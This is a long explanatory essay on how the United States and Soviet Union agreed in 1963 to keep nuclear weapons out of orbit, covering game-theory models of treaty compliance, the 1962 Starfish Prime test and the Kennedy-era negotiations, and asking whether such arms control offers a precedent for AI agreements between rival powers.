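# Nuclear and space arms control as a precedent for AI agreements between rival powers

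## How can rival states limit a weapon when no one stands above them?

No state is publicly known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised in 1963 not to do so, and in 1967 the promise became Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which is still the foundation of space law. The Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the two rivals close to nuclear war only a year before they made the promise. No world body had the power to forbid them to put nuclear weapons in space. The United Nations Security Council came closest, but each of them held a veto there.

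The claim is narrow. States have exploded nuclear weapons in space. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton device, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The device went up on a rocket and never orbited the Earth, but according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025), the explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. There are also other weapons in orbit now. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has some there. *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* (O'Meara, 2026) reports that experts think they are probably radio jammers.

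According to Porteous, the United States in the 1960s could not have detected a warhead aboard a satellite already in orbit. Cotterell is careful to write only that no country is *known* to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit (*Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, 2026). In November 2026, German media reported that Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite by the end of the year, but the reports leave out how confident the intelligence analysts were (Lewis, *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, 2026). Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026).

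Some people infer from this history that if enemies could keep bombs out of orbit without a world government, the United States and China might be able to limit artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way and stay as independent as before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents how researchers already borrow from nuclear treaties when they design AI agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty modeled on the nuclear nonproliferation agreements. The *Summary* of the draft states that the international community "knows how to solve this kind of problem".

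Others think the inference fails at the first step. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons (NIPP, 2026). Shaw, Herzog and Potter favour restraint, but in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) they also doubt that AI suits the old treaties, because its main effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through objects that inspectors can count. Whether any of them is right depends largely on how the nuclear agreements worked and what a state gives up when it signs one.

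### Consent and authority

Sovereignty is a state's right to decide for itself, with no higher authority to command it. A sovereign state must obey only the rules it has accepted. Signing a treaty is one use of sovereignty, and the treaty binds the state because the state agreed to it.

An international authority could inspect, license, own or punish without needing each state's new consent each time. The United States proposed one for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Under the orbital ban, by contrast, each state judges for itself whether the other is complying and how to respond.

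Two states can let inspectors into each other's missile factories without creating an authority above them, as long as each state can refuse the next demand. The weakness of relying on consent is that a state can withhold it when a rule most needs support. Cotterell notes that Russia did so in 2024, when it vetoed a Security Council draft that reaffirmed the ban in Article IV.

### What counts as arms control

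The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon calls theirs the most widely used definition in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). They describe arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, who share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, reducing the cost and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

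Rival states can agree to arms control without being friends or even reducing their weapons. In an article of the same year, *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling doubted that the level of armament would necessarily fall. The motives can also be selfish, since a government may sign a limit partly because it hurts its rival more. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer sorts the motives into disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that policymakers have usually pursued more than one at a time.

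In the stricter sense used in treaties, arms control is an agreed limit between potential enemies on making, placing, testing or using weapons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes misunderstanding less likely but doesn't limit any weapon. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for all AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures because they restrain neither country's AI and include no way to enforce or check compliance.

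*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A state can do some of this from outside the other's territory with its own satellites, sensors and spies, which diplomats call national technical means. For some limits that is not enough, so the parties agree to on-site inspection, in which the other side or an agency visits the places where a state makes or keeps the items the agreement limits.

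*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly after a scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, but perhaps only if they can verify each other's compliance. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit fits that argument badly, because rivals agreed to it in the 1960s despite having poor means of verifying it. The ban relies entirely on national technical means, such as each state's own satellites and radar, and these were still limited at the time.

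### How a promise can enforce itself

One reason two rivals might keep such a promise, even with no court or police above them, is that each expects to go on dealing with the other. A small repeated game with invented numbers shows how that expectation could be enough.

Two states choose each year whether to arm or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If one arms in secret while the other holds back, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1. If the game lasts only one year, each scores higher by arming whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both arm and get 1 when they could have had 3.

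In a version of the game with no fixed end, each state holds back until the other's cheating comes to light, then arms every year after that. The weight a government gives to next year compared with this one is *d*. At *d* = 0.9, a gain next year counts for nine-tenths as much as the same gain now.

Suppose cheating comes to light after one year. The cheater gains 2 in that year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Restraint pays when the losses are at least as large as the gain:

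2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … ≥ 2

The left side adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so the condition is *d* ≥ 0.5. If discovery takes two years, the cheater gains 2 + 2*d* before the losses begin, and the condition becomes *d*² ≥ 0.5, or *d* of at least about 0.71. If it takes ten years, *d* must be at least about 0.93. A deal can therefore survive slow detection, but only if the governments are patient. The victim does all the enforcing, by going back to arming.

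The gain from cheating matters as much. If secret arming were worth only 3.5, because the weapon was of little use, a deal could survive five years of concealment with *d* at about 0.72. The more valuable weapon requires nearly the same patience when discovery takes two years. So a ban that is hard to check can still last if states gain little by cheating, which is one possible explanation for the orbital ban.

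The game makes restraint look easier than it is. Permanent mutual arming is as stable as mutual restraint, because a state that expects its rival to arm has no reason to stop. The rivals therefore still have to negotiate their way from arming to restraint. The game also leaves out false alarms, which would lead a state to punish a rival that hadn't cheated. Finally, the game has only two players. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the arms control of the two Cold War superpowers can be extended to three nuclear peers.

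The model fails if a cheater can gain a lasting, decisive lead. The threat worked because discovery cut the cheater's payoff to 1. If a head start is still worth 2 per year after discovery, *d* has to be at least 0.67. If it is worth 3 per year, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile, because after discovery the cheater is no worse off than if it had complied, and it keeps the early gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for temptation on roughly this scale, from states that would spend billions of dollars to defeat the monitoring of an AI agreement.

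### Monitoring that reveals too much

If restraint can be self-enforcing, it should be much more common. Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from this puzzle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. By their figures, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could in principle have negotiated the same political results for less. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove that it is not arming by letting the other side inspect. They ask what makes inspection so unattractive to states.

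In their model one state may arm and the other may monitor it, though Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can arm. Cheating, once exposed, sends both states back to the arms race or war they would have had without a deal. A deal that relies only on the monitor's own intelligence is possible when

*d* · (λ + τ(1 − λ)) · *S* ≥ *d* · λ · (*W* − *V*) − *k*

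The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort to arm costs *k* and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. Success raises what the cheater could get from a conflict to *W*, compared with the *V* it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it. The left side is the deterrent. *S* is the total value the deal saves compared with punishment. The cheater forfeits its reward if the effort comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the monitor spots it first, which happens with probability τ. When τ is high enough, the deal needs no inspectors.

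When τ is too low, the arming state has to open itself to inspection. Inspectors looking for banned weapons will also see how thin the ammunition stocks are, where the air defences have gaps, and who guards the leader. The monitoring state may then gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness for the monitor to trust it, but not so much that the monitored state is unsafe. Often no level of openness meets both conditions, and both states arm although both would have preferred a deal. Donald Brennan expressed an early form of this idea in 1961, in a definition that Arms Control Wonk reprints. He held that arms control should remove more danger than the control measures themselves add.

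Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal would be possible even over a weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly, provided that monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing except compliance. In the simple game, the decisive lead from such a weapon prevents a deal. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would only start, in full view, the same race it would have run without one. That state might demand better terms for holding back, but some terms would leave both sides better off than racing.

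Rival states have seldom been able to check each other's compliance with arms limits without exposing too much about their own forces. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories that built airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could detect the change. Britain refused inspectors for fear that they would see how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, spy satellites made possible the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I) of 1972. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came only after negotiators found a narrower form of inspection than the "anytime anywhere" access first proposed.

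In the grimmest case, Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, following other research, attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

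The cases fit the theory well, but the fit may be overstated because officials who have other reasons to keep inspectors out can cite security as a more respectable one. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s decided their military's objections had more to do with covering up waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Earlier scholars mainly blamed domestic politics. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* argues that domestic hawks win the argument because the trade-off is real, which seems right for Iraq but is harder to prove elsewhere.

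In their view, three things could ease the trade-off: better sensing from outside, more open societies, and a third party that looks at everything but reports only whether a state complies. Such a monitor would not need power over either side, but both would have to trust it, and the inspectors in Iraq were also supposed to be neutral. A capability requires more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian goods, and AI software seems to fit that description better than a battleship does. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of MIRI's draft treaty, concedes that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Nuclear inspectors could at least rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control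 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent test for whether an AI system will do harm.

### Timeline, 1946 to 2026

Porteous and Cotterell give the main dates of the orbital ban. Shaw and colleagues, Lonergan, Lewis, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To* (2026) cover the recent events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejects it. |
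| 1960 | President Eisenhower proposes a ban on nuclear weapons in space, with verification through the United Nations. |
| July 1962 | The United States explodes Starfish Prime. President Kennedy questions whether every agreement needs inspection. |
| October 1963 | The UN General Assembly adopts Resolution 1884 against nuclear weapons in orbit. |
| 1967 | The Outer Space Treaty turns the promise into law. |
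| 1972 | The SALT I agreements limit missiles that satellites can count. |
| 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree to abolish land-based intermediate-range missiles, with inspections. |
| 2024 | Washington says that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denies it and vetoes a UN resolution reaffirming the ban. In November the United States and China affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons. |
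| 5 February 2026 | New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expires without a replacement. |
| September 2026 | The United States acknowledges having weapons in orbit, and agrees the SI Dialogue with China. |
| November 2026 | German media report that Russia may soon launch a nuclear-armed satellite. Russia denies it. |

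## What would a nuclear weapon in orbit have been good for?

How much either side could have gained by breaking the orbital ban depends on how useful the weapon would have been. Around 1960 many serious people expected a bomb in orbit to be very useful. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had been telling American audiences for years that the first nation with a bomb-dropping space station might "virtually control the earth". Buono follows this idea from science fiction and lecture halls into the Pentagon in *Lunartics!*, a chapter of the history *The Province of All Mankind*. From 1958 the US Air Force paid contractors to study a strategic base in orbit and satellites that carried weapons. According to The Space Review, the studies remain classified more than sixty years later.

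### Surprise and intimidation

American early-warning radars faced north because the shortest route for a Soviet missile ran over the Arctic. A weapon in orbit could arrive from the south. On 16 March 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an election rally that his engineers had built a "global rocket" that could fly round the world in any direction, so American radars no longer mattered. "You expect it through the door and it comes through the window," he said. *Russia Has New Global Rocket* (NZPA-Reuter, 1962) reported that the White House declined to comment.

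A low orbit would also shorten the warning. Radar can detect an object 200 kilometres up only once it comes within about 1,600 kilometres, and a satellite covers that distance in less than three and a half minutes. A long-range missile climbs above 1,000 kilometres and comes into view much sooner. The lost minutes mattered most to bombers, which had to leave the runway before the warhead landed. In 1967 Washington revealed that the Soviet Union was developing a missile that would enter orbit but drop its warhead before completing a circuit. According to Time's *The Space Bomb*, the Pentagon thought the missile was meant mainly for attacking bomber bases.

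Soviet officials also hinted at bombs that would stay in orbit. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the US government, collected their statements in *Soviet "Orbital Rockets"* (1965). In December 1961 Khrushchev said that the rockets that had carried the cosmonauts Gagarin and Titov could carry other loads and land them anywhere. In February 1963 Marshal Biryuzov announced that a satellite could now fire a rocket on command from the ground. The service thought Moscow had good reason to want to look strong then, because Soviet missiles had left Cuba only a few months earlier.

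US intelligence analysts took the psychological effect seriously. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963), which the State Department has since published, they compared an orbiting bomb to a "sword of Damocles" that would seem to hang over everyone in a way that missiles in silos did not. They thought Moscow might offer to remove the bomb if the United States stopped orbiting observation satellites. But they expected resentment, since the bomb would endanger neutral countries as well as enemies. They thought the Soviet Union was less likely than not to orbit one in the near term.

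### Where is the satellite when the order comes?

A satellite in low orbit can't wait above its target. The time *T* that it takes to circle the Earth depends on its distance *r* from the Earth's centre:

*T* = 2π√(*r*³/*GM*)

*GM*, the strength of the Earth's gravity, is about 398,600 km³/s². At an altitude of 200 kilometres, the orbital radius *r* is about 6,571 kilometres, so the period *T* is about 5,300 seconds, or 88 minutes. The Earth turns about 22 degrees in that time, so the satellite crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres further west on each orbit.

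Suppose the target is Washington and the satellite passes over both poles. The circle of latitude through Washington is about 31,000 kilometres long, and the satellite crosses it twice on each circuit, once northbound and once southbound. If the warhead can steer up to 1,000 kilometres to either side of the satellite's track, the two crossings put about 4,000 kilometres of that circle, or 13 percent, within reach. Washington is then within reach on about one circuit in eight, or twice a day. An attacker who chose to strike at a random moment would wait about six hours on average. If the warhead can steer only 500 kilometres, Washington is within reach once a day.

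An orbit whose northernmost point is near Washington's latitude would instead bring the satellite past the city three or four times a day. But those passes come on consecutive orbits, which leaves most of the day uncovered. A missile can leave its silo at any moment and arrive in about half an hour.

More satellites would shorten the gaps. Eight in well-spaced orbits would bring one within reach of Washington about every 88 minutes, and nearly two dozen would cut that to half an hour, matching the missile. Those numbers are for dropping one bomb on one city. To hit several cities, the attacker needs a separate warhead near each at the same time, because a staggered attack would give away the surprise. The intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have to keep 80 to 200 weapons in orbit to strike 10 to 25 targets within an hour or two. That is also eight weapons per target,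 but the analysts don't show their arithmetic, so the match may be partly coincidence.

### The orbital bomb against the missile

Most of the details below come from the same estimate. Its accuracy figure applies to the fairly simple weapons the Soviet Union could have built first.

| | Bomb in orbit | Missile on land |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Has to wait for a pass near the target | Can leave at any moment |
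| Accuracy | Half the warheads land within 9 to 19 km of the aim point | Better, with an equal or larger explosion |
| Working life | About a week at 185 km, several months at 555 km | Years, because crews can service it |
| Cost | Over five years, more than five times as much for a small force | The basis of the comparison |
| Safety | May come down anywhere if controllers lose contact | Stays under guard on home soil |
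| Command | Needs a radio link, or a timer set in advance | Crews stay beside it, but can't call it back after launch |

The analysts estimated that the large force would cost $4 billion to $12 billion to set up and as much again every year. They put Soviet spending on all long-range bombers, missiles and missile submarines at $6 billion to $6.5 billion a year, excluding research. These were rough estimates based on American experience, because the analysts had no direct evidence of a Soviet programme, but the orbital force would still look extravagant even if they were far off. *Lunartics!* records that President Eisenhower's National Security Council had also found orbital bombing inefficient and costly.

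The orbital weapon's one advantage was in command. Leaders could not recall a missile launched by mistake, but they could leave a bomb in orbit while they decided whether to use it. American planners called a recallable weapon of this kind the Positive Control Bombardment System. A 1963 article in the Soviet army newspaper *Red Star*, translated by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, warned that if a meteor fooled the radars, hundreds of armed satellites might go up within minutes, and the other side might take that for the start of a war.

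Analysts expected a bomb exploded in orbit, at an altitude of 185 kilometres, to cause negligible blast and fallout on the ground and too little heat to start fires. The warhead had to come down to damage a city by blast, so the satellite had to carry braking rockets and a heat shield, which left less weight for the bomb. Other satellites were much easier targets than cities.

### Starfish Prime

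In July 1962, after two failed attempts, the United States military exploded a nuclear weapon in space to learn what it would do to missiles, satellites and radio. A Thor rocket carried the 1.4-megaton warhead from Johnston Island to an altitude of 400 kilometres, about 1,450 kilometres from Hawaii. It exploded at 11 p.m. Honolulu time on 8 July, which was already 9 July in Greenwich, so both dates appear in the literature.

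The details of the test were secret, but the public knew roughly when it would happen. In *The Cosmic Bomb*, a later chapter of the same history, Buono describes sailors lining the docks at Pearl Harbor and the Miss Hawaii pageant stopping so the audience could watch from nearby rooftops. A white flash gave way to green, then pink, then deep red. The colors were an artificial aurora, created when charged particles from the bomb followed the Earth's magnetic field down into the atmosphere. People saw it from as far away as New Zealand.

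The explosion also produced an electromagnetic pulse, which drives currents through long wires such as power lines. The pulse cut communications between Kauai and the other islands (Boatman, 2022, *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*). It also put out about 300 streetlights on Oahu, according to Scientific American, but Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites a Sandia National Laboratories report that only 1 percent of the lights failed.

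The lasting harm came from electrons. The bomb's radioactive debris emitted them at close to the speed of light, and the Earth's magnetic field trapped them. A trapped electron spirals around a magnetic field line and bounces between the northern and southern hemispheres while drifting around the planet. Electrons from a single explosion therefore spread into a belt around the whole Earth.

American scientists knew this could happen. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, had hoped to disable incoming missiles with a shell of trapped electrons, and three small explosions over the South Atlantic in 1958 had confirmed that Earth's magnetic field would hold them. Starfish Prime was about a thousand times as powerful. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that its belt was stronger than scientists had predicted and lasted longer,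 for at least ten years. Porteous writes that large parts of space were inhospitable to spacecraft for five years.

Few satellites failed immediately. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, shows that most of the damage built up as satellites passed repeatedly through the radiation belt. The solar cells of two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, lost 22 percent of their output within a month. Transit 4B stopped transmitting 24 days after the test and TRAAC after 36. Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, ran short of power after 104 hours. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, was launched the day after the explosion. One of its two command decoders began to fail in August. Engineers revived it for a time by changing the commands they sent, but the command system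 failed permanently in February 1963. Ground tests traced the fault to radiation damage in a few transistors.

The usual count of eight damaged satellites out of 24, which Porteous also gives, combines satellites that were in orbit when the bomb went off with others launched later. Conrad and colleagues write that the 24 were in orbit "or were launched in weeks following", but their own table seems to list 24 that were already up, once a duplicate entry is removed, and eight more launched between July and December. So 24 is probably right for the night itself. But of the nine damaged satellites they list, only Transit 4B, TRAAC, Ariel 1 and OSO-1 were in orbit that night. The other five were launched into the radiation later, the last at the end of October, by which time Soviet tests had begun to add to it.

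Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center has a different list, which includes two more satellites that were already in orbit, the American Injun 1 and the Soviet Kosmos 5. Together the lists give six out of 24. The true figure may be higher, since neither government had much reason to publish the failures of its secret satellites.

### Why the attacker suffers too

The magnetic field traps electrons that can damage any country's satellites. The United States set off the bomb, and most of the satellites known to have been damaged were American. Further high-altitude tests could also have endangered an American astronaut, so in September 1962 the Kennedy administration postponed them until Walter Schirra had returned from orbit. After the flight, an Air Force spokesman said the leftover radiation would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 kilometres.

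But the damage need not be equal on both sides. Soviet satellites of the time kept much of their electronics inside thick pressurised containers, which Conrad and colleagues suggest may have protected them better. A country that depends less on satellites also has less to lose, which is one reason the suspected Russian anti-satellite weapon worries Western governments. Cotterell puts the number of working satellites today at about 15,800. RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025) finds that shielding commercial satellites against a nuclear explosion would cost too much to be practical. Replacements bound for the same orbits would have to wait for the radiation to fade.

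Any state with nuclear missiles could repeat Starfish Prime without a bomb in orbit, so keeping bombs out of orbit took away very little of the two governments' ability to wreck satellites.

### What the two sides gave up

Both powers therefore gave up a weapon that was militarily worse than the missiles they already had. The 1963 estimate ranks it below them on reaction time, reliability, vulnerability, accuracy and choice of targets. The analysts also expected to see test flights at least a year or two before the Soviet Union had an accurate and reliable system, so neither side had much reason to fear that the other would suddenly pull ahead. In the repeated game, cheating would have gained either side little, and the preparations would have been fairly easy to see.

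Moscow probably gave up more than Washington. It was behind in missiles but ahead in heavy rockets, and the analysts thought an orbital force might appeal to Soviet leaders who wanted to stop looking inferior. Comparing accuracy and cost doesn't capture the value such a force had for them in prestige and bargaining. The analysts declined to give a firm estimate for 1965 to 1970 because space technology was changing so fast that it might produce weapons nobody could yet foresee.

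Some officials wanted to keep the option for that reason. Eugene Zuckert, the US Secretary of the Air Force, argued in 1962 that if anyone was to control space militarily, it had to be the United States. *Military Strategy*, a Soviet book that Marshal Sokolovsky edited the same year, similarly argued that it would be a mistake to let the other camp gain any superiority in space. Porteous reports that Kennedy's advisers at first unanimously opposed a ban, but they were worried about inspection and spy satellites, so their opposition is weak evidence that they wanted a bomb in orbit. In July 1965, almost two years after the UN resolution, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev boasted of having enough "orbital rockets" to defeat any aggressor. The resolution did not stop states from developing or stockpiling them.

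The military case against weapons in orbit also rested partly on the cost of launching them. Lieutenant Colonel Szutar, a US officer writing in 2026 about long-range strikes from space in general, agrees that such strikes have not been cost-effective so far, but argues that launches are now cheap enough to reconsider them.

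## How did Washington and Moscow agree in 1963 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit?

Although a nuclear bomb in orbit was a poor weapon, Washington and Moscow took six years to agree not to put one there. For most of that time, each side set a condition that the other rejected. The Americans wanted inspectors to examine rockets and satellites before launch, and the Soviets wanted the United States to give up its missile bases abroad. Once both sides dropped their conditions, they reached agreement in about four weeks.

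### Inspectors and bases

Early in 1957, before anyone had put a satellite into orbit, the United States proposed international verification of the testing of space objects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Outer Space Treaty*. In August the Western powers included an inspection system for outer space in a wider plan for partial disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* (2024), the Soviet Union refused because it was preparing to test its first intercontinental missile and launch the first satellite. It had little reason to accept foreign inspection in a field in which it was about to take the lead.

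The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Within days, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered to discuss space separately from the August plan. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles Says US Ready to Talk* (1957) described the offer as an apparent reversal of American policy. No agreement followed. By 1960 both sides had included space in rival plans for "general and complete disarmament", under which every country would give up almost all its weapons in stages. One American official called that goal "pie-in-the-sky". As long as the orbital ban was part of these plans, neither government had to decide whether it wanted the ban for its own sake.

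In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. That treaty provides for inspections, and Eisenhower wanted "appropriate verification" in space too. The Soviet Union answered with linkage, making one agreement conditional on concessions about another matter. It would not restrict space to peaceful uses unless the United States also closed the foreign bases where it kept short- and medium-range missiles. The Western powers replied that this would upset the military balance. The Soviet demand had some logic, because Moscow was ahead in heavy rockets but had no bases near the United States. A ban on space weapons alone would have limited the Soviet advantage in rockets without affecting the American advantage in bases.

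Inspection caused a similar deadlock in the talks on a nuclear test ban. In 1961 Khrushchev complained that the proposed controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party", according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Moscow objected to control by an international authority, so it wanted a veto over inspections and a board of three, instead of a single administrator, to run the detection system. Buono writes in *The Province of All Mankind* (2025) that Soviet leaders also feared inspectors would see how weak their arsenal was beside the American one, an example of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

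### The committee that protected the spy satellites

In spring 1962 Canada's foreign minister surprised American negotiators in Geneva by proposing a ban on nuclear weapons in space that did not depend on wider disarmament. The Kennedy administration had not decided how to respond. On 26 May, in National Security Action Memorandum 156 (NSAM 156), President Kennedy told the State Department to form a committee on space negotiations.

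Starfish Prime exploded in July 1962, so the administration can't have been grappling with Soviet propaganda about it in March, when Porteous says the committee was formed. Kennedy announced in March that the United States would prepare to resume testing in the atmosphere, which may explain the error. The order, in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memorandums*, instead gives the "great national security importance" of satellite reconnaissance as the reason for the committee. Kennedy wanted a negotiating position that would not restrict the spy satellites or compromise their secrecy.

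The membership reflected that purpose. According to a list kept by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency in charge of the satellites, the members included NRO director Joseph Charyk, Paul Nitze from the Defense Department, Herbert Scoville from the CIA, Robert Seamans from NASA and Alexis Johnson from the State Department. Adrian Fisher of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was also a member, as were Jerome Wiesner and Carl Kaysen from the White House. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department specialist on the Soviet military, was executive secretary.

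An inspector who opened an American reconnaissance satellite to look for a bomb would also see its camera. Even the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) was secret until 1992. The satellites also had a legal problem, since the Soviet Union held that spying from above violated its sovereignty. On 10 July 1962, the day after Starfish Prime (Washington time), the National Security Council adopted guidance on both problems. Under the guidance, reproduced in the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), officials were to say "observation" instead of "reconnaissance" where they could. They could not agree to inspection before launch, or to declare what each satellite was for and what it carried, except in some cases under a specific disarmament agreement.

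The exception produced an odd policy. The same guidance kept the orbital ban inside a treaty on general and complete disarmament that would put inspectors at every missile and space launch. The United States was therefore demanding inspection in a treaty few people expected to see, while avoiding it almost everywhere else.

The committee first advised negotiators to "make clear their firm opposition" to a separate ban, because it lacked inspection. American policy still favoured a ban as part of general disarmament, and Buono mentions disagreements within the committee, so Porteous overstates the position in calling it unanimous opposition to any ban on weapons in space.

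### Kennedy's question

Kennedy was ready to accept the advice, but first asked whether the committee had considered a ban that each side would check by its own means. Garthoff answered that this option had not received a "full appraisal". In a July memo, Kennedy ordered one and asked "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects". He thought a plain declaration might serve American interests if nothing better was available.

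Kennedy was asking whether the United States might be better off with a promise it couldn't check. Until then, American officials had mostly treated such promises as worthless. The United States had no plan to put bombs in orbit, so it would give up little by promising not to. A Soviet bomb passing overhead would cause political trouble even if it had no military use, and *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* gives this as the administration's motive for the ban. ACDA worried more that, after the first bomb, each side would build weapons to destroy the other's satellites, then defences against those weapons, in what the agency called a "grim game".

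Some supporters of arms control were unconvinced. Schelling thought much of the outcry against bombardment satellites was intellectually lazy. He argued that a few such satellites might make war less likely if they made it harder for Khrushchev to be sure of getting away with a surprise attack.

In August Kennedy issued a further order, NSAM 183, which the State Department's *Volume Summary* dates to the 27th. He told officials to defend the American space programme in public by distinguishing peaceful from aggressive uses of space, instead of civilian from military ones. On that distinction spy satellites were peaceful and bombs in orbit were aggressive, so a ban on the bombs would make the satellites easier to defend.

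On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a White House-approved speech in South Bend, Indiana. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that either country could already put thermonuclear weapons in orbit, but that doing so was "just not rational military strategy". The United States had no programme to do it. Gilpatric asked nothing of Moscow in return, but he publicly tied American restraint to Soviet restraint by warning that if the Soviets put such weapons in space, the Americans would follow.

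The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, objected. Earlier that year they had told the defense secretary that disarmament without full verification would endanger the country and that full verification required "unhampered inspection", according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1962). They now argued that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, and that a ban would hamper American military programmes in space and set a precedent for agreements without inspection. They also argued that a ban would let Moscow develop the weapon in secret without fear that the United States would overtake it. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

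The Joint Chiefs' strongest argument was the danger of a secret Soviet head start. But the promise under discussion covered only placing weapons in orbit, so the United States could keep working on them. The Soviet Union could too, and a later memo in the NRO's files shows that officials in Washington expected Soviet leaders to cite this freedom in defence of their "orbital rockets".

Kennedy overruled the objections on 2 October 1962. Kaysen recorded in a memo to the Secretary of State and others, which became NSAM 192, that the president had read the Joint Chiefs' comments and approved a separate measure for outer space. The memo asked officials to inform Kennedy before they presented the proposal at the United Nations or anywhere else.

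On 17 October, the day after Kennedy learned that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, Fisher approached the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. They answered that a ban on orbital bombs would have to come with the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia.

### From Cuba to the test ban

The missile crisis made both leaders more willing to negotiate. In their last messages of the crisis, Khrushchev proposed that they keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy hoped for "real progress". The crisis also made the Americans more cautious. The NSAM 156 committee spent the following spring planning what to do if the Soviets put bombs in space. In August 1963, while still negotiating the agreement, Kennedy prepared for a possible violation by giving top priority to Project 437, which would use nuclear-armed Thor missiles to destroy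 satellites.

The test ban came before the agreement on orbit. For years the test-ban talks had stalled over how many inspections a year were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. In the autumn of 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter in the room. The Soviets believed afterwards that Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that the figure was eight to ten. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused to accept any inspections.

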